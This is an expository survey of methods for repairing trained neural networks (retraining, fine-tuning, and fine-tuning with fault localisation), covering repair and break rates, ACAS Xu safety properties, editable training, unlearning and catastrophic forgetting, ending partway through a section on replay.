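# Repairing deep neural networks by retraining, by fine-tuning, and by fine-tuning with fault localisation

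## What it means to repair a trained network

Repairing a neural network means changing it after training so that it behaves correctly on inputs where it used to fail, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Much of this work comes from software engineering. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 repair methods, 72% of which appeared in software engineering or formal methods venues. Testing and verification can show that a network gives wrong outputs, but neither removes the errors, as *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out.

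Developers who find a fault after training can repair the network in three broad ways. They can retrain it on its old data with the failing inputs added. They can fine-tune it without fault localisation, adjusting it using mainly the failing inputs and without locating the fault inside the network. Or they can fine-tune it with fault localisation, first running a diagnosis that attributes the fault to particular neurons or weights and then changing only those.

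### Layers, weights and training

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, known as the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The outputs of one layer then become the inputs of the next. In the notation of Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

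v⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾ v⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)

where W⁽ⁱ⁾ is that layer's table of weights and σ its activation function. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the highest score usually decides the prediction.

Training sets the weights. Developers choose a loss function L, which measures the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers, and then lower it by gradient descent. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, give the basic step, which moves each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

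w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here α is the learning rate, or step size. Training repeats such steps over many passes through the data and produces a large set of weights that no developer set for a particular purpose. Developers can usually trace a bug in ordinary software to a line of code, but a network's wrong output has no corresponding line, and the weights that produce it also help to produce correct outputs for other inputs.

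A toy network from Sotoudeh and Thakur, with one input and three hidden neurons, shows why repair is difficult. The graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight segments that meet at kinks. Changing a single weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope of one segment, but it also moves the kink where that segment begins from 1 to 0.5. Inputs between 0.5 and 1 therefore fall on a different segment than before. Fu and Li (2021) make the general point in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that changing even one weight can affect a network's outputs across the whole input space.

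### The repair problem

Liang and colleagues write N_θ for a network with parameters θ, meaning all its weights and constants. A specification consists of a pre-condition φ, which describes a set of inputs, and a post-condition ψ, which describes the acceptable outputs for those inputs. The network satisfies the specification if every input that meets φ produces an output that meets ψ. Given a network that violates at least one specification on a list, the repair problem is to find new parameters θ′ such that N_θ′ satisfies all the specifications on the list.

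Under this definition alone, a useless network that ignores its input and always returns the same permitted answer would count as a successful repair for many safety specifications. Liang and colleagues therefore add what they call the minimal patch requirement, which is that the change should affect the original performance as little as possible. They report that researchers quantify this by minimising either the distance between the old and new parameters, ‖θ′ − θ‖, or the difference in accuracy, |acc(N_θ′) − acc(N_θ)|.

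Both measures have flaws. Fu and Li object that parameter distance may be a poor proxy for change in the network's behaviour, since a tiny change in weights can shift many outputs. They prefer to minimise the largest gap between the old and new outputs over the whole input domain. The accuracy difference is closer to what users notice, but it is an average, so newly fixed inputs can offset newly broken ones.

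Some recent work also relaxes the demand that the specification hold completely. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) require that a measure of violation fall to or below a threshold τ and that accuracy on clean data drop by no more than a tolerance ε. The violation might be the share of attacks that succeed against the network, or how differently it treats two demographic groups. A change that corrects 95% of the targeted failures could well solve the problem that Sun and colleagues set, although it would not solve the problem as Liang and colleagues define it.

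### Specifications over points and over regions

The simplest specification is a finite list of inputs with the right answer for each. Sotoudeh and Thakur use a nine-class version of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. It correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary test images, but only 18.6% of 752 natural photographs from a collection known for fooling such classifiers. For example, it labels a photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. The specification requires the correct class to receive the highest score for each of the 752 photographs, which anyone can check by running the network once on each.

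Other specifications cover a region, which contains infinitely many inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The system selects a network for each class of encounter based on the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. *SpecRepair* (2021) lists the five inputs as the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (keep course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the class with the highest.

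Ten safety properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀, describe how the system should behave. Property φ₂ covers encounters where the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. In these encounters, "clear of conflict" must never receive the highest score, because the action with the highest score is the least advised. The pre-condition is a region in a five-dimensional space of distances, angles and speeds. No number of test runs can prove that the property holds throughout this region, so proving it requires a verification tool that checks whole regions at once.

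Verification work has found that most of the 45 networks violate at least one property. Liang and colleagues count 35, while *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) counts 36. Most of these networks violate property φ₂. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) counts 34 that do.

The ACAS Xu networks are tiny by current standards, so success on them is weak evidence that a method scales. Their original training data are also not public. Researchers instead sample random points from the input space, and the 2023 counterexample-guided study uses the original network's scores as its reference. "Preserving performance" then means matching the original network's outputs, whether or not they are correct.

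### Measuring a repair

Inputs that the network gets wrong before the repair are negative inputs, and inputs that it gets right are positive inputs. Two rates describe what happens to them:

- repair rate = negative inputs that become correct ÷ all targeted negative inputs
- break rate = positive inputs that become wrong ÷ all positive inputs

The percentages of inputs repaired and broken have different denominators, often vastly different, so results are easy to misread. Tokui and colleagues warn that breaking 1% of the positive inputs, which the network classifies correctly, does far more harm than repairing 1% of the negative inputs, which it misclassifies, does good. One of their networks, a traffic sign classifier, is right on about 12,156 test images and wrong on 474. Repairing 1% of the failures fixes about five images, while breaking 1% of the successes spoils about 122.

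Liang and colleagues supply a formula that puts the two rates on one scale. If a share q of inputs was positive before the repair, u is the repair rate over all negative inputs and v is the break rate, then the share of correct outputs afterwards is

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u.

Overall accuracy rises only if (1 − q)u exceeds qv, so the repair rate must be more than q/(1 − q) times the break rate. For the traffic-sign network, that factor is about 26.

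The imbalance grows when a repair targets only one kind of error. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repairs a vision transformer, a large image classifier, that is right on about 91% of 10,000 test images from the CIFAR-100 collection. One experiment targets the pair of classes that the network most often confuses, and achieves a repair rate of 95.2% with a break rate of 0.9%. The test set contains only 21 of the targeted errors, so the repair fixes 20 images but breaks about 80 of the roughly 9,100 that the network had classified correctly. The repair may still be worth making if the targeted confusion is dangerous and the new errors are harmless, but the percentages don't measure harm.

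Definitions also vary between papers. *Arachne* (2019), an early search-based repair method, counts an attempt as successful only if the repair rate is above zero and the break rate is exactly zero. You et al. report a "negative flip rate", which divides the newly broken inputs by all test inputs rather than by the positive ones. On their ImageNet classifier, which starts at 71.7% accuracy, a negative flip rate of 1% equals a break rate of about 1.4%. Their printed formula for the repair rate also divides by all test inputs, but this must be a mistake. They report repair rates above 20% for a network that fails on only about 2% of its inputs, which is possible only if the rate is a share of the failures.

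Drawdown is the loss of original performance that a repair causes. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute it as the accuracy of the original network minus that of the repaired one, on inputs unlike those used in the repair. Because this is a net figure, a repair that breaks ten inputs and fixes ten others has a drawdown of zero, and one that fixes more than it breaks has a negative drawdown. Drawdown equals the break rate only when every input in the set is positive.

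In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) distinguish keeping overall accuracy from keeping each individual success, and note that industrial customers differ in which they ask for. In a case study at Fujitsu, they tried to repair a car-image classifier's errors on partly hidden cars. They kept overall accuracy, but the classifier got some images wrong that it had previously classified correctly. Tokui and colleagues observe that in safety work, engineers may have to investigate every new failure even when the total number of failures has gone down.

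A repair generalises if it also corrects unseen inputs that fail in the same way. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of an ACAS Xu network shows how generalisation relates to the other measures. The network, N₂,₉, violates property φ₈, but their method could not handle the full five-dimensional region, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of it. The repaired network provably satisfies the property everywhere on those slices. They then tested it on 5,466 other points where the original network had violated the property, and it was right on 5,176 of them (94.7%), leaving 290 violations. It was also right on every one of an equal number of points where the original network had been right. The guarantee covers only the slices, so the 94.7% is an empirical result.

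### Why the repair set and the test set must be separate

The repair set is the collection of inputs that a method uses to change the network. Scores on this set are very little evidence that the repair generalises. For example, one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's baselines runs gradient descent until the network handles every input in the repair set correctly, so it always scores 100% on that set when it finishes. Only failures that the method has never seen can show whether it corrected a general pattern or just those inputs. Side effects also need to be measured on unseen inputs, because a method that checks a sample of positive inputs during repair will tend to look harmless on that sample.

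You and colleagues found that some earlier work used part of the test data for the repair itself, or evaluated candidate repairs on the test set instead of a validation set. They warn that both practices risk data leakage and overly favourable results. Their own comparison splits the data into four sets. For the image collection CIFAR-10, these are 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation (to pick the best repaired version), 5,000 for repair and 5,000 for the final test. Ishimoto and colleagues, like Tokui and colleagues, instead take the repair set from the original training data and leave the test set whole.

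Even a separate test set may contain few of the failures targeted for repair. In the 18 repair tasks of Ishimoto and colleagues, it contains between 8 and 42. With eight, each image changes the repair rate by 12.5 percentage points.

### Three paradigms

The three ways of repairing a network differ in which weights they may change, what data they need, how they protect the network's old behaviour, and what they guarantee. The descriptions below cover typical methods, and some individual methods depart from them.

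| Paradigm | Weights that may change | Data | Protection for old behaviour | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All | The original data or a stand-in, plus the failures | The old data stay in the training mix | Usually none |
| Fine-tuning without fault localisation | All, or a layer chosen without diagnosis | Mainly the failures | Early stopping, a penalty on change, or a solver that keeps the change minimal | None with gradient descent; the stated specification with some solvers |
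| Fine-tuning with fault localisation | Only the neurons or weights that a diagnosis blames | The failures and a sample of positive inputs | Few weights change, and the search penalises breakage | Usually none |

The paradigms differ greatly in how much of the network they change. Retraining may change every weight. Ishimoto and colleagues, who use fault localisation, select 472 weights in their main experiment, or 0.01% of the weights in the block they repair. A smaller change need not have fewer side effects, though many authors expect it to. The toy network above shows why, and the roughly 80 broken images came from changing only those 472 weights.

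The three-way division comes from the related-work survey of Liang and colleagues, whose own framework includes both a retraining method and a method with fault localisation. They use "fine-tuning" broadly. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the term only for gradient descent on a small set of newly collected failures, and present their own method, which computes new weights for one layer with a linear programming solver, as an alternative to it. Liang and colleagues classify that same method as fine-tuning without fault localisation. The broad definition is useful for grouping methods by whether they diagnose the fault before changing anything, but it puts methods with a proof and methods without one under the same heading. Whether "fine-tuning offers no guarantees" is true may therefore depend on which paper's definition is used.

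Other authors classify repairs differently. Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish repairs to the training program, to the data and to the model. Fu and Li put retraining and gradient-based fine-tuning in one class, direct changes to weights in a second, and the addition of new structure to the network in a third. They place Sotoudeh and Thakur's method in the third class.

Faults in the training code or in the design of the network fall outside all three paradigms. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023) studies mistakes such as an unsuitable activation function, a missing layer or too high a learning rate. Fixing them means finding a better configuration, and testing a candidate generally requires training the network again. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), also by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, uses "fault localisation" in a different sense,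 to mean identifying the wrong loss function or setting in a developer's program. The output is a list of programming mistakes rather than scores for individual neurons or weights.

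## Retraining on the old data and the failures

Retraining is based on the idea that a wrong output is a sign that something was missing from the training data. It needs the most data of the three paradigms and is the most similar to ordinary training.

### The procedure

The developer first collects failures from testing, user reports or a verification tool that finds inputs on which the network violates a specification. Each failure then needs a target output. A person can label a photograph, although Zhang and Chan, in *Plum*, warn that more inputs mean more labelling and that collecting enough inputs may be impractical. A safety property may not specify a single correct output. For example, property φ₂ of ACAS Xu only forbids "clear of conflict" from receiving the highest score, so the developer must still choose a target from the many outputs it permits.

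The failures are usually few compared with the original data. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi et al., 2020) uses 1,000 failures, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. Many methods therefore add similar inputs to the failures, either generated or picked from unused data, before mixing them with the original data. Training then uses gradient descent to lower a loss over the mixture.

The developer also needs a rule for when to stop training. Yu and colleagues stop when the loss on validation data has not fallen for ten passes through the data. Liang and colleagues stop when the improvement in safety has levelled off for ten passes, partly because a shorter run changes the network less. Finally, the developer tests the repaired network on failures and positive inputs that were not used in training. For ACAS Xu, *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*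 checks for side effects on a large grid of inputs, excluding the points where the original network violated the property.

"Retraining" can mean training from scratch or continuing from the existing weights. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, use it in the first sense and object to the amount of computation required. Liang and colleagues start from the existing weights, which saves computation and initially preserves the network's old behaviour. A network trained from scratch may disagree with the old one on individual inputs even if it is just as accurate overall, but it inherits nothing from the faulty weights. This matters little for most repairs but is essential when the aim is to remove the influence of some of the old data.

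### The two-part loss

A repair has to correct the failures and keep the old behaviour. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, put both aims into one weighted sum, and Liang and colleagues use the same form:

minimise α · L(failures) + β · L(original data), where α + β = 1

The first term measures how far the network's outputs on the failures still are from acceptable ones. The second measures the network's error on the original data.

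With α = 1 and β = 0, the loss counts only the failures, so the network may forget what it learned from the old data. With α = 0 and β = 1, training continues on old data that the network has already learned, so it changes little and the failures remain. Yang and colleagues describe this second setting as minimising the change in the parameters, but the loss penalises only errors on the old data, not the distance between old and new weights, and the weights can change a lot without causing errors.

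The balance also depends on the number of examples, because Liang and colleagues sum the errors in each term rather than averaging them. If the old examples outnumber the failures ten to one, the old examples carry far more weight even at α = β = 0.5.

When sampled inputs labelled by the original network replace missing data, the second term is exactly zero before training starts. Any later increase measures how far the repaired network differs from the original.

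### Two repairs of the same aircraft networks

BIRDNN, by Liang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues' method, which comes with a tool named Veritex, both retrain ACAS Xu networks with this loss. They differ in how they describe the failures and in what they train the network to output instead.

BIRDNN builds new labels from the network's own correct outputs. It draws random points from the regions of the input space where the network violates a property, and sorts them into positive and negative inputs. If a region contains no positive inputs, BIRDNN widens it by a small margin δ on every side until some appear. For each negative input, it compares the network's wrong output with all the correct outputs it has collected, and averages the k closest. The closest outputs are those with the most similar scores, so their inputs may be far apart. If the average satisfies the property, it becomes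 the new label. Otherwise BIRDNN uses the closest correct output.

The fallback is necessary because the average of outputs that satisfy a property can violate it. Suppose one output gives "clear of conflict" a score of 5, weak left a 6 and everything else 0, while another gives "clear of conflict" a 5, weak right a 6 and everything else 0. Both satisfy property φ₂, since "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score. Their average gives "clear of conflict" a 5 and the two weak turns 3 each, which violates φ₂.

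Every label that BIRDNN assigns therefore satisfies the property, but it may not be the best advice for that encounter. The repair set also includes the positive inputs from the same regions, labelled with their old outputs, so training preserves those outputs while changing the wrong ones. In the ACAS Xu experiments, negative inputs made up 10% of the training data, and α and β were both 0.5.

Veritex computes the exact set of unsafe outputs that the network can produce, instead of sampling the failures. It can do this because a ReLU network is linear over each of many small regions of its input space, just as the graph of the one-input network described earlier is made of straight segments. Each region maps to a convex set of outputs. Veritex finds where these sets overlap the forbidden outputs, then traces the overlaps back to the inputs that cause them.

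The corners of the overlaps supply the training signal. For each corner y, Veritex finds the nearest safe output ŷ, places it slightly beyond the boundary, and adds the distance to the loss:

L(failures) = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖, summed over all corners of the unsafe output region

After each update, Veritex recomputes the unsafe region, and it stops when the region is empty or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. An empty region proves that the network satisfies the property everywhere. However, computing the region is NP-complete, so the running time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Veritex also requires ReLU networks, whereas BIRDNN needs only the outputs and works with other activation functions too.

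Liang and colleagues ran both methods on three ACAS Xu networks, one that earlier work had classed as easy to repair and two that it had classed as hard:

| Network | BIRDNN retraining | Veritex |
|---|---|---|
| N₃,₃ (easy) | 1.3 s | 5.0 s |
| N₁,₉ (hard) | 174.7 s | over 3 hours |
| N₂,₉ (hard) | 87.5 s | 2,167 s |

They list 100% test accuracy for both methods on all three networks. Their own run of Veritex on N₁,₉ timed out after three hours, so they quote a time of 11,250.7 seconds, slightly more than three hours, from the work that introduced the tool. The accuracy they list for Veritex on that network presumably comes from there too.

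BIRDNN is faster largely because it skips the exact computation, so unlike Veritex it does not prove that the repaired network has no violations. Both methods used 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points drawn uniformly from the input space, and they reach the same score on the test points. If 5,000 independent random points show no violation, up to about 0.06% of the sampled space could still be in violation at 95% confidence. A uniform sample also does not reflect how often each kind of aircraft encounter occurs.

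Liang and colleagues also quote results for ART, a method that trains safe ACAS Xu networks from scratch. It took 68 to 88 seconds per network, so training from scratch is quick for networks this small. Accuracy was between 89% and 98%. Yang and colleagues attribute ART's lower accuracy to its rough approximation of the network's possible outputs, so the gap is weak evidence against training from scratch.

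Yang and colleagues extend their method to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, without correct labels. Their example is a simulated rocket lander. Veritex finds states in which the network takes an unsafe action. New training episodes start from those states and penalise each unsafe action. The network then learns from a mixture of these episodes and its old experience, which serves the same purpose as the original data in other repairs.

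### Making more of a few failures

Adding a few failures to a large training set may barely affect the retrained network, and adding many copies of them encourages the network to memorise them. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried several ways of turning a few image failures into more useful training data.

*MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) diagnoses a network's faults to choose new training images. It cuts the network off after one hidden layer, freezes what remains and trains a new output layer on top. The new layer's weights indicate how much each neuron counts towards each class. MODE compares these weights for correctly classified and misclassified images to find the neurons that contribute mainly to the mistakes. It then scores unused images by how strongly they show the features that training should encourage or avoid, and mixes the best ones with random images at a ratio of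 1 to 3. MODE counts as retraining here, even though it locates faulty neurons, because it uses the diagnosis to select data and then lets all the weights change. Ma and colleagues believed that nobody could fix a network by altering individual weights directly, but later repair methods try to do this.

On networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing, MODE raised average accuracy on the faulty class from 75% to 93% in about seven minutes. Retraining on random images from the best available image generator raised it to 85% and took 78 minutes. Retraining on the misclassified images alone raised it to only 78%, and in one example lowered accuracy on the digit 1 from 81% to 77%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues checked results on the test set after each batch of new images to decide when to stop. A more direct test of the selection step compared 1,000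 real images selected by MODE with 1,000 picked at random from the same held-back data. On a face-recognition network, the selected images raised accuracy on a faulty class from 65% to 84%, and the random ones raised it to 72%.

In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, Ren, Yu and colleagues used the failures to learn how to distort the training images. Their method, FSGMix, has a fixed list of operations, such as rotating an image or changing its contrast. For each failure, it searches for a weighted blend of these operations that would make the network classify the image correctly. It then fits a probability distribution to the successful weights and samples new weights from it to create more training images. On CIFAR-10, a network retrained on the old data plus 1,000 failures correctly classified 15.4% of unseen failures of the same kind without blending, and 27.2% with FSGMix. AugMix,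 a general-purpose method that blends the same operations at random, reached 26.3%, so learning the weights added little. The test was also favourable, because Ren and colleagues had created the failures by applying those same operations to ordinary test images.

The same experiment roughly measures how much the old data contribute. With AugMix, training on only the 1,000 failures gave 22.3% accuracy on unseen failures, four percentage points lower than training with the old data included. With FSGMix, the difference was less than half a point.

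DeepRepair, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses style transfer to redraw the training images in the visual style of the failures. If the failures are foggy photographs, a clear training photograph of a dog becomes a foggy one and keeps its label, "dog". DeepRepair groups the failures into five clusters and favours those near the centre of a cluster as style examples. Training adds a penalty for classifying the altered versions of an image differently from the original. The failures serve only as examples of style, so the loss does not use their labels.

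Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on three network designs and 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and snow. The repaired networks correctly classified 35% to 80% of unseen failures, all of which the original networks had misclassified, without losing accuracy on clean images. On Gaussian noise, the simplest network reached 55% with DeepRepair and 36% with AugMix, a general augmentation method. For the most capable network, the gap narrowed to 68% against 66%, and AugMix did better on several other corruptions, such as defocus blur. General augmentation may therefore be enough for a strong network, even when the developer has examples of the specific failure.

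### Preparing a network for later correction

Sinitsin and colleagues do the computationally heavy training before the failures appear. Their method, editable training, trains a network on its ordinary data so that a few steps of gradient descent can later correct a mistake without changing much else. It counts as retraining because the preparation uses the original data, although each later correction is a small amount of fine-tuning.

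The method simulates corrections during training. It takes a training image, assigns it an arbitrary label, and runs up to k steps of gradient descent until the network gives that label. Training then adjusts the weights that the network had before the correction, so as to lower

L_base + c_edit · L_edit + c_loc · L_loc

L_base is the loss on the ordinary task. L_edit is positive if the correction has not succeeded within k steps. L_loc measures how much the correction changed the network's predictions on other inputs. Training backpropagates the gradient of this sum through the correction steps, so the network moves towards weights that can be corrected quickly with little effect on other predictions. The constants c_edit and c_loc set how much ordinary performance the developer is willing to give up for this.

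On CIFAR-10, Sinitsin and colleagues made 1,000 separate corrections, each giving one test image a random label. With plain gradient descent, a single correction changed the test error by an average of 3.8 percentage points in an ordinary network and 1.42 points after editable training. The error rates before correction were almost the same, at 6.3% for the ordinary network and 6.34% for the editable one. Editable training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. Using a different form of gradient descent and restricting it to one part of the ordinary network reduced the average change to 1.77 points without the extra training time. Combining those choices with editable training reduced it to 0.86 points. Increasing c_loc tenfold reduced it further, to 0.65 points, but raised the error rate before correction to 7.19%.

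For ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Sinitsin and colleagues started from existing networks and prepared them in under 48 hours on one graphics card. They then corrected 1,000 natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, this time using the true labels. Each correction changed the test error by 4.54 points in the original network and by 0.15 points in the best prepared one. The change was 1.62 points in a control network trained only to reproduce the original's predictions, so most of the reduction came from the extra training rather than the simulated corrections. Still, the change in the prepared network was about a tenth of that in the control. In German-to-English translation, preparation reduced the quality lost per correction from 0.76 to 0.35 points of BLEU, a standard translation score.

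*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) credits Sinitsin and colleagues with being the first to edit what a network knows by training it in advance to be corrected. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) raises two objections. This preparation changes the network's weights, so the prepared network may not make the same predictions as the original. Keeping it close to the original during training also requires a second copy of the network, which takes up a lot of memory when the model is very large. A company that has already tested and approved a network would have to test it again after preparation, before correcting any mistakes.

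### Weaknesses and replies

Liang and colleagues list three weaknesses of retraining: it can be expensive, the original data may be unavailable, and changing every weight can introduce new errors.

Sampling inputs at random solved the data problem for ACAS Xu, whose networks take five numbers as input. It would work far less well for photographs, since random pixel values almost never form a recognisable picture. Veritex can also repair a network without training data, by setting β to zero and relying on the computed unsafe region, but this removes the protection for any behaviour that the property does not cover. If the original data were private, a developer may have to find similar public data, and the repair then protects the old behaviour only to the extent that the two datasets are similar.

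Retraining time depends heavily on the size of the network and on where training starts. Ma and colleagues repaired a small digit classifier in five minutes, compared with up to 20 minutes for its original training. Their two image classifiers with 20 million parameters took about ten to thirteen hours to repair, even though each repair used only 4,000 new images. Starting from existing weights and choosing the data carefully reduce the time needed, but every step still computes a gradient for all the weights.

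Results also vary between runs, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Zhang and Chan describe the usual response, which is to run the same training several times and keep the best network. They object that a network chosen for its high test accuracy may do worse on validation data, which casts doubt on whether it generalises. Their own method, Plum, tries several repair strategies and ranks them by accuracy on both sets. Most of the strategies come from an earlier method, Apricot, which trains several copies of the network on random subsets of the data. For each misclassified image, Apricot averages the weights of the copies that classify it correctly (A) and of those that do not (B), and changes a layer's weights L to

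L + αA − βB

where α and β are small step sizes, unrelated to the weights in the two-part loss. It then continues training on the full data. Plum gained 2.49% in test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.11% on CIFAR-100, more than Apricot or MODE. But once Plum has picked a strategy, it returns the network with the highest test accuracy, so its own results still contain some of the optimism that Zhang and Chan criticise.

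New errors, which Zhang and Chan call a typical side effect of repair, are the hardest problem to rule out. Old data in the mixture discourage errors on those examples and similar inputs, but may include few examples of rare kinds of input. Veritex checks every listed property again after each update, so it would catch a change that fixed one property and broke another, but not a new error that none of the properties covers.

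### Retraining as the standard for unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a network, for example after a person invokes the right to have their data erased. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which retrains the network from scratch without the deleted data, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to imitate that result. Most studies judge an approximate method by how closely its network matches a retrained one.

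A network trained from scratch on the remaining data cannot have learned anything from the deleted examples, whereas the old weights already reflect them. Retraining from scratch is therefore the natural baseline, even for developers who lack the resources to do it routinely.

Li and colleagues object to this standard because retraining may be impossible on small devices with little computing power, and because it is hard for an outsider to verify. A retrained network often gives much the same outputs on the deleted data as the original did, so a dishonest company could leave its network unchanged, claim to have retrained it, and show an auditor outputs that look right.

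Li and colleagues instead treat unlearning as repair in reverse. They attach a small patch that makes the network misclassify the deleted example while leaving its other outputs alone. An auditor can check the misclassification with a single query. However, a network retrained without a particular photograph of a cat would often still recognise the cat, so the patch doesn't aim to match retraining. The forced mistake shows that someone changed the network's answer, but not that the photograph's influence on the weights is gone. Li and colleagues tested their method on small classifiers, and their results don't establish how much computation it would need on a large language model compared with retraining one.

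## Fine-tuning on the failures by gradient descent

The simplest form of fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and runs gradient descent on the failures alone, with a small learning rate so each step changes the network only slightly. This is the easiest kind of repair to try, but it removes the part of the loss that preserved the old behaviour.

### Cost and side effects

Fine-tuning takes little computation because it uses few examples and starts from a network that is already mostly right. One pass over 1,000 failures takes a fiftieth as many gradient calculations as one pass over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that training SqueezeNet takes days or weeks. Fine-tuning it on 100 of their difficult photographs took as little as four and a half minutes without a graphics card, and fine-tuning it on all 752 took up to two and a half hours.

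These repairs lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 8 to 15 percentage points. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur trained a handwritten-digit classifier to read digits in fog, using ten digits at many densities of fog. Accuracy on clear digits fell by 56 points at a learning rate of 0.05 and by 8.3 points at 0.01. On the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉, fine-tuning corrected all but 216 of 5,466 unseen failures, but it broke 650 of 5,466 unseen positive inputs (11.9%). It also left 181 errors in the repair set, where the original network had made only three, and it had not finished when they stopped it after 78 minutes.

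Developers rarely know the right learning rate in advance, so the total effort includes several attempts. A failed attempt doesn't show that the repair is impossible, since another setting might have worked.

### Why correcting one input breaks another

Researchers call this loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. The usual explanation starts from a first-order approximation, which *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (2025) gives in this form:

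f(θ + Δθ, x) ≈ f(θ, x) + ∇f(θ, x) · Δθ

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output on input x responds to each weight. A step of gradient descent on a failing input a moves the weights along a's own gradient, so the output on another input b changes by about

−α · L′(a) · [∇f(a) · ∇f(b)]

Here α is the learning rate and L′(a) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on a, which is negative when that output should rise. The bracketed term is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is large and positive when the two outputs respond to the same weights in the same direction, and zero when the gradients are at right angles. The table of these inner products for all pairs of inputs is the neural tangent kernel. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) uses this approximation for fine-tuned networks because fine-tuning usually changes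 the weights only a little.

A linear score makes the effect easy to see, because its gradient with respect to the weights is simply the input and the approximation is exact. Suppose the weights are w = (1, −1), the score is w · x, and a positive score means class A. Input a = (1, 2) scores −1 but should be positive. Adding 0.4 · a to the weights gives w = (1.4, −0.2) and repairs it:

| Input | Correct sign | Score before | Inner product with a | Score after |
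|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 2) | positive | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| b = (1, 1.5) | negative | −0.5 | 4 | 1.1 |
| c = (2, −1) | positive | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each input's score rises by 0.4 times its inner product with a. The model got input b right before the repair and now gets it wrong. The score of c does not change, because c is orthogonal to a.

No smaller step would have corrected a without breaking b, because a's score turns positive only when the step exceeds 0.2 · a, and b breaks at 0.125 · a. Changing the weights by (−6, 4), which is at right angles to b, leaves b's score unchanged and raises a's to 1, but lowers c's from 3 to −13. No pair of weights classifies all three inputs correctly. Large networks have many more weights, so a solution that corrects a and keeps every old answer is more likely to exist, but gradient descent on a alone has no term that favours it.

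The same reasoning applies within each layer of a deep network. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) derives the gradient of the loss for a weight matrix as δkᵀ, where k is the matrix's input and δ is the error at its output. The inner product of two gradients is therefore (δ_a · δ_b)(k_a · k_b). Two examples interfere most when the layer represents them similarly and their errors point in similar or opposite directions. A failure that closely resembles many positive inputs is thus harder to correct safely than an unusual one.

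According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a language model forgets a fact only when interference in favour of a competing answer exceeds the right answer's lead. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) bounds the forgetting in one step by a constant times the product of the learning rate and the square root of the current loss. Failures tend to have a high loss at the start, so the first steps of a repair may cause the most forgetting.

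The approximation predicts the effects of small weight changes much better than those of a whole fine-tuning run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested it on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They made small changes to the weights in chosen directions and predicted how the margins of individual facts would change. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998, yet five predictions of forgetting based on the same approximation failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the approximation. The gradients change as the weights move, just as the kink moved in the toy ReLU network. Su and Zhang could still bound the chance of forgetting for facts whose sensitivity to the weights changed little compared with their margin,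 and this bound held in all 112 test conditions.

### Protections and what they cost

**Replay** mixes some old examples into the fine-tuning:

minimise L(failures) + λ · L(old examples)

Replay uses the same two-part loss as retraining, but with a small sample of the old data instead of most of it. Each replayed example adds computation, and a poorly chosen one may not help. In the linear example, replaying c would not protect b. Some methods therefore replay the examples on which the next step would worsen performance most. Replay needs the original data or a substitute. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) has the language model generate the substitute, which is possible because language models produce the same kind of text they were trained on.

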